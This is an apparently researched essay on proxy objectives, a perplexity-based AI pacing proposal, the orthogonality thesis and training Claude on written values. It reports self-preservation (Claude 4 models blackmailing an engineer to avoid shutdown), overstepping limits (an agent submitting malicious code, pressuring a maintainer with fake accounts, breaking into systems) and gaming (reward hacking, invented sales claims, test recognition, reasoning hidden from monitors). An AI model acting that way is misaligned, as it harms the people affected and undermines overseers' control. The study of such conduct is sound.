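Part of the worry comes from measurement. Field (2026) explains in *'Sock puppets'* that training rewards models for high scores, not for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that, in a British government safety test, submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

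However, a takeover within three years sounds less like a slow drift towards easy goals than like the second part of *What failure looks like*, which describes systems that acquire influence for its own sake and cause a sudden breakdown. The percentages are also one expert's judgement. Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, so his doubts about it carry weight, but there is no record of similar events from which to calculate the odds.

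### Who sets the objective

In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), the economist Maximilian Kasy agrees that AI systems optimise measurable objectives, but argues that the important conflict is between people, over who sets those objectives. In his view, those who control the data, computing power and expertise choose objectives that suit them, and he proposes giving everyone affected a share of that control.

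If the problem is that good measures are hard to find, an operator should welcome a better one, but if it is a conflict of interest, the operator will keep the old measure even after seeing its effects. An AI system can have *direct alignment*, meaning it serves its operator's goals, without having *social alignment*, meaning it serves the goals of everyone it affects.

In several cases the operator fooled itself, which is a failure of direct alignment. Klarna, OpenAI and the company behind the hospital score all changed course once they saw the results. Kasy's diagnosis doesn't explain why these organisations chose measures that worked badly for them.

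In other cases, such as content farms, streaming fraud and the firms in the Medicare pilot, whoever used the measure benefited from it while other people were harmed. Better measurement alone would not change these operators' behaviour, because they have no reason to adopt it. Any correction so far has come from other organisations, such as Deezer, or CMS when it sent warning letters.

X belongs partly in both groups. Angry replies may have increased activity on the site, but the company says it reduced their influence, perhaps because it expected to lose users otherwise.

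Even when operators fooled themselves, other people usually suffered most. In those cases, though, the operators had a reason of their own to put things right.

Kasy seems right about content farms, fraud and much of the Medicare pilot, but wider control would not remove the need for a measure. CMS is a public agency that answers to an elected government, and it still chose to pay for refusals that are not overturned. A council of patients could well have chosen a better rule, but like CMS, it could not easily have established whether a particular patient needed an injection.

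### The case for measuring

The alternative to a flawed measure is often a person's unaided judgement, which may be worse. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, and the rules did at least as well in nearly all of them. Shah, discussing Clarke's example of predictive policing, wasn't sure that people who thought it over would prefer higher crime, higher costs and human bias to lower crime, lower costs and a biased algorithm. Clarke agreed that an algorithm with an easy goal can be the better choice, but added that using it may set a precedent for later, more powerful systems.

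Measures also make decisions easier to challenge. Researchers found the bias in the hospital score because every patient had a recorded score they could compare with the patient's illnesses. If doctors had filled the same places by instinct, the bias might have been just as large and much harder to prove. Outsiders can argue about X's weight for replies because X published it.

This advantage has limits. In the discussion of Clarke's essay, one reader noted that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook showed somebody a post, because you can ask the editor. But the editor's explanation may be sincere and still wrong, and a company can rerun an algorithm with one input changed to see what changes. How much a measure improves an organisation's accountability depends largely on whether the organisation lets outsiders see the records.

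Most of the corrections in the table were also measurements. When arXiv received too many papers, for example, it responded by counting them. People who object to a number generally need another number to show what is wrong with it.

### Language models as judges

Language models can now score many things that once required a human reader, such as whether a post expresses caring, whether an answer flatters the user, or whether a sales pitch invents a product feature. This weakens the argument that organisations must settle for measuring clicks and costs. In terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a developer can add an omitted attribute to the objective, so the optimiser no longer gains by sacrificing it.

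The new score is still a proxy. It is a model's rating of a text, so a system trained on it will learn to produce whatever that model rates highly. Gao and colleagues saw this with reward models in 2022. Today's better graders have probably delayed the point where a higher score stops meaning a better text, but they haven't removed it. In Patel's interview, Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

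A judge can also only evaluate the information it receives. A model reading a chat can tell that an answer sounds balanced, but not whether the user's marriage improved. This is an everyday version of Shulman's camera problem, and even a more intelligent judge would need information from outside the conversation to solve it.

Training on the score makes it less useful as an independent check. It would be sensible to train on some judges and keep others back, as Chen and colleagues did when they hid one benchmark from their agents. Even a hidden judge becomes less useful over time, though more slowly, because a company that keeps discarding models with low scores is also selecting for high ones.

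### The dispute over perplexity

AI companies are now arguing about a measure for their own industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Labs would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

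Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th piece of a text with $N$ pieces, then

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Here $L$ is the *loss*. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Developers calculate the loss after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text.

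Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is a single number that keeps falling as pretraining improves, whereas benchmarks become useless once models score near the maximum. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity "a natural metric to track".

In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his own company's loss curve and raised three objections. The first is that loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of an index by Epoch AI:

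| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) says that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Perplexity would not have reflected most of the company's progress in that time.

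Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a company builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and no limit would ever apply to it. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual choice of training data was a trick.

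The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Kaplan considers reinforcement learning the riskier stage. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A cap on one measurable stage could therefore increase work in the stage that most needs watching. The model of omitted attributes would predict this, except that here labs would be staying under a limit instead of raising a score.

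The limit could still be useful. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight models whose perplexity stays the same improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading labs, the limit could slow progress by up to half. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, and labs that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else.

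Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its faults. They argue that a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and that labs could amend the standard as problems appeared. They are more worried that labs would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly if the limit ended or somebody broke it, so they would also like to restrict that research. Pachocki had already acknowledged several weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing labs and the neglect of progress outside pretraining.

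Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, and a lab near the limit would have a reason to score badly on all of them. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the labs to check the figures for models that nobody else can use.

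## Whether AI systems can judge which goals are worth pursuing

Auditors usually catch a bad objective only after a system has begun to pursue it. A system that could recognise a bad objective itself would need less watching. According to the "values amplification" claim, AI systems can't do this. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether intelligence leads to good goals. Real conversations and training experiments now also provide evidence about language models.

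### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He defined intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to reach a goal. A machine could therefore be highly intelligent and have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

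He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one whose main goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's thesis resembles a view of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes that giving to charity is good will give only if they also have a desire that giving would satisfy. On this view, a machine could learn every fact about what is good and still have no motivation to pursue it. Philosophers still disagree about whether Hume was right, but Bostrom's thesis doesn't require him to be. Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, a strong enough desire might outweigh them, or a highly intelligent machine might never form those beliefs.

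Bostrom also distinguished being intelligent from being fully reasonable. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will happen on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought the preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

The thesis leaves open which goals a particular kind of training tends to produce.

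### Could an intelligent system reject its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two different senses. To escape human control, a machine would need to be able to think about almost anything, as people can. But they argue that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for a narrower ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.

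Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. In the usual story, the program can work out that a bribe would help it win, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why a program that could think about things so far removed from the board could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. People can reconsider even the goals they grew up with, so it seems arbitrary to assume that a more intelligent machine could not.

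In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) accepts that a machine could think about its goal. But he argues that it needs some standard for deciding whether another goal would be better, and its present goal is the only standard it has. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. It will judge each choice by how many paperclips would result, and will almost always keep its goal. It could also understand that killing people causes suffering, but that fact would give it no reason to stop.

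Häggström does describe a case in which the machine would change its goal. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first one adopts ecosystem protection as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it agrees. The first machine accepts because this leads to more paperclips.

Häggström's reply assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind, and he concedes that this makes the argument slightly circular. The argument would fail if three disputed claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them must act on them. Müller and Cannon doubt that we can simply assume a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. But people often do things they sincerely believe are wrong, which gives Häggström some support.

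Häggström seems right that being able to reflect on a goal doesn't give a system a motive to change it. But his paperclip maker has a single, clearly defined goal. He contrasts it with people, who often don't know their final goals, try out several, and are open to influence. Language models may be more like people in this respect. They learned from human writing, and a few words of instruction can change what they pursue, so it may be easier to teach them better values but also easier to override those values.

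### Values in Claude's conversations

A feed ranker like X's can't judge what is worth showing or object to its weights, but a chatbot can say that keeping people angry to sell advertising is wrong and refuse to write posts meant to anger them.

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic examined what values Claude expresses in ordinary use. They randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and used a language model to remove those in which Claude's answers depended mainly on facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the values in each conversation. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

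This process produced the 3,307 values that the Dewey Labs newsletter mentions, but the number depends on how finely the labels are divided. For instance, "accuracy" and "analytical rigor" count separately. The researchers grouped similar labels into 266 clusters, and then into five broad categories. Three-quarters of the values appeared less than 0.04% of the time.

The five most common values were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. All five are mainly about doing a task well, so a system could have all of them and still pursue a worthless goal. Values that bear on whether to do a task at all, such as "harm prevention", appeared mostly when Claude disagreed with a user.

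The researchers also classified how Claude responded to the values users expressed.

| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing, or suggesting another way to see the matter | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No clear values to respond to | 35.7% |

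Claude usually went along with what users valued, which is a fairer description than Dewey Labs' claim that it mostly mirrors them. Huang and colleagues measured mirroring by checking whether the same value label applied to both the user and Claude. When users expressed a value and Claude supported them, the labels matched 20.1% of the time. That is well short of "mostly", though the measure misses cases where Claude agreed in different words.

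An AI system that goes along with users may still be using judgement. Claude gave its strongest support to users who valued things like community building, which a system with good values of its own would also support. Cases in which users wanted something harmful are more informative. When Claude strongly resisted, users had typically expressed values such as "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism", and the mirroring rate fell to 1.2%. But many of these requests probably broke Anthropic's usage rules, so Claude may have been applying a learned prohibition rather than weighing whether the goal was worthwhile.

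The study has other limits. A Claude model judged Claude's conversations, and it may have been biased towards finding helpfulness in them. The researchers also defined a value as something that appears to guide a response, so the results describe behaviour and can't establish what, if anything, Claude cares about.

### Training on written values

Some of Claude's values come from a document. Anthropic has written a "constitution", a statement of how Claude should act and why, and uses it to produce training material. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe three stages:

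1. Before the model learns to act as an assistant, it trains on documents that other language models have written. Some discuss the constitution, and others are stories about AI systems that behave well.
2. It then trains on example conversations in which the assistant handles hard questions in line with the constitution.
3. Finally, it goes through reinforcement learning in a variety of situations, including ones where users ask for harmful help.

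The first stage uses documents because they taught the constitution's contents better than conversations did. The researchers suspect that a model learns most of its facts from documents during pretraining. If new facts appear only in an assistant's answers, the model may partly learn that assistants make things up.

The researchers wanted to fix a failure in Claude 4 models, which had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. One model reasoned that being decommissioned would end its ability to serve its assigned goal, so it should use the engineer's affair against him. The researchers concluded that earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so a model acting alone with an email account relied on what it had learned from the internet about how AI systems behave in dramatic stories. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario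 had a name other than Claude.

Researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each one chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training material | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 3% |
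| Nearly three times as much of this material | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |
| The same advice before Claude revised it to fit the constitution | 19% |

The second row is surprising because copying good choices helped only a little, even though every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test. Learning the reasons for those choices helped a lot.

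The advice material is the best evidence that the training taught something general. The person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the model never practised resisting temptation itself. This material contained about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of direct examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of bad behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on situations resembling the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

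Documents and stories also helped without any examples of the test. In another experiment, they reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

A model might learn to recite the constitution without following it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the document better also blackmailed less, so the training taught them more than recitation. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this difference persisted even in Opus 4.5. They had apparently learned who Claude was supposed to be without fully identifying with the character.

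### How far the training carries over

Later evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), who leads research at Anthropic on the internal workings of models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update dates from December, seven months after the constitution experiments.

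*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares copies of a model that OpenAI trained on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The bad documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. On more realistic tests of chatbots and agents, the good and bad documents led to similar scores.

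The two companies' experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. Anthropic's documents described the specific character the model was supposed to adopt, and the company combined them with carefully revised conversations. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived later reinforcement learning, but that training used situations designed to make the model harmless, which would tend to preserve good behaviour. OpenAI's reasoning training had a different purpose. Training a model heavily on mathematics, code and business tasks may therefore erase some of what the documents taught it.

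Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its score when training rewards it. If a written value conflicts with a reward, the model trains on both and won't necessarily follow the written value.

### Knowing, caring and acting

Much of the disagreement about whether AI systems have a sense of what is worth pursuing comes from treating three abilities as one: knowing what people value, caring about it, and acting on it when the system's objective rewards something else.

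Language models know a great deal about what people value. They can explain why a broken promise matters and predict that most readers will condemn it. But their knowledge has gaps. They often side with users whom other people judge to be in the wrong, and even the best models barely beat chance at identifying the safety research that experts consider promising.

Caring is much harder to establish. A model's statement that it cares is weak evidence, because the model has learned from millions of similar statements by people. Consistent behaviour across unfamiliar situations, including when the model thinks nobody is watching, would be better evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), judged most current models "pretty well aligned". He said he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want over what a typical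 person would want, if each could think longer and know more. But he remained very worried about future models, and he based his judgment on the behaviour of systems that people could still check fairly easily.

Testers have often learned about a model's motives by reading its written reasoning, as when Opus 4.6 decided not to pay Bonnie's refund. Checking motives this way is getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If more of the reasoning stays inside the network, testers will need tools that examine the network's internal activity.

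The clearest weakness of AI systems is that they can fail to act on a value under pressure. The models in the sales experiments invented product features despite instructions to be truthful. Claude models also broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

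In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, came close to measuring the gap between what a model knows is harmful and what it does. The institute replayed the test that Christiano cited, in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. In some replays, it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not make attacks less frequent. Yet when the testers separately asked the model about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

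This counts against the idea that models misbehave only because they think they are playing a game, although the model may not have believed what the testers told it. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

Training can give a model values and other dispositions that override its stated objective. Claude resists some users' requests, and the models trained on ethical advice almost always gave up a goal rather than blackmail someone. These dispositions are not always useful, as Claudius's discounts showed.

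### Systems that support flourishing

Researchers and companies disagree about how much of this judgement they should try to build. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, including researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose systems that remain safe but also actively support human and ecological flourishing. A chatbot can follow every safety rule and still flatter its users or waste their time. The researchers compare today's safety work to twentieth-century psychology, which learned a lot about treating illness but much less about what makes a life go well.

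This approach might spare developers from fixing each bad habit separately. A model whose goal was to help someone live well would already have a reason not to flatter them. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching broad principles improved behaviour the training had never covered, which gives this idea some support.

But flourishing is very hard to measure because it includes health, close relationships, meaning and character, and what matters most varies between cultures. Any score would be another proxy, and Laukkonen and colleagues warn against treating well-being as a single quantity to maximise. Their proposal will be useful only if developers can train AI systems to support flourishing without reducing it to such a quantity.

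### Hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks the single score is part of the problem. In her values-based approach to design, developers would stop substituting non-evaluative measures for values and stop assuming that if two options aren't equal, one must be better.

Suppose a university has to choose between an original but disorganised researcher and a careful but less imaginative one, and neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slight improvement to one, such as one more good reference, should make that one the better choice, but usually it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par". A person then has to decide what to stand for, and the university may become a different kind of place depending on whom it chooses.

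A standard reward can't represent this. For any two numbers $r_A$ and $r_B$, either one is larger or they are equal, so a system that maximises reward will always find a winner or a tie that the smallest change in either reward would break. Chang would have machines recognise hard choices and leave them to people. This seems sensible for hiring or medical treatment, but a feed that ranks thousands of posts for each user can't refer every close call to a person. Someone would also have to teach the machine to recognise a hard choice, which takes a good deal of judgement.

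### Wise machines

Psychologists and computer scientists including Igor Grossmann and Yoshua Bengio have proposed building "wise" AI. They focus on skills for situations where nobody can calculate the right answer, such as recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, considering other people's perspectives, and knowing when to look for more information. A system with these skills might have noticed that Andon Labs' café had no sales outside opening hours because it was closed.

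One reason to doubt that AI systems can judge which goals are worth pursuing is that this skill is hard to train. Giving wise advice doesn't meet most of Wei's conditions for a task that AI can easily learn, so developers would probably have to rely on people or models to judge whether an answer seems wise. A model trained on those judgements might learn only to sound thoughtful.

An AI that judges goals well could also cause problems, because people who get excellent advice from it may stop practising judgement themselves and become less able to notice when the advice is bad. This is a stronger objection to an AI that gives verdicts than to one that points out what a person has overlooked. The second kind can help by noticing different things from its user, even if it is no wiser.

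### Tools that leave the goals to people

Microsoft is taking a more restrictive approach. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes very capable systems that work on particular problems within limits, rather than an unbounded, highly autonomous system. In September 2026 the company published a draft code of conduct for its models. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page code will guide development from 2027. Microsoft has asked for feedback on the draft, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

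THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The last requirement directly addresses the behaviour in the cybersecurity incidents. It requires the model to rank its objective below its limits, which doesn't take a deep understanding of what is worthwhile.

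Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence about how well its models would follow it. The difficulty of teaching written values applies here too. An instruction to stop is simpler than a theory of the good life, but a model still has to follow it when continuing would earn a high reward.

Leaving goals to people also protects only the people who get to choose them. An obedient system would have helped route a motorway in Atlanta to separate white and Black communities. Limits on harmful actions can prevent some of this, but whoever writes those limits has already judged which goals are acceptable.

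### Who would be choosing?

An AI system that judges for itself which goals are worth pursuing could take important choices away from people. Laukkonen and colleagues call this risk paternalism, and want users and communities to decide what their systems pursue. If someone asks an AI to help them spend less time online, they have authorised it to discourage another hour of videos. An AI that decided by itself that they watched too much would be imposing a goal on them. The same person could also choose a system that only follows instructions.

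Refusing a request leaves people freer than quietly steering them does. If a chatbot refuses to write a threatening letter, the user knows that it refused and can still write the letter, whereas a user steered towards a different career may never notice. An AI can therefore have fairly firm views about what it will not do and still leave people in charge of their own lives, provided it is open about those views.

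Even open refusals can restrict people if only a few companies supply the models everyone uses. More than a billion people use these systems each month, so one company's idea of a worthwhile goal could influence more people than any single employer's or school's. It would also be misleading to call that idea the machine's own, since Claude's values, for example, come partly from a constitution that Anthropic wrote and can change. Giving a machine more judgement may give its developer more power, which is one reason Laukkonen and colleagues want many separate bodies to oversee AI instead of one.

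A system could also question an objective without the authority to replace it. Before Klarna cut its customer service costs, for instance, an AI adviser might have asked how many customers the company could accept losing, and left the decision to Siemiatkowski.
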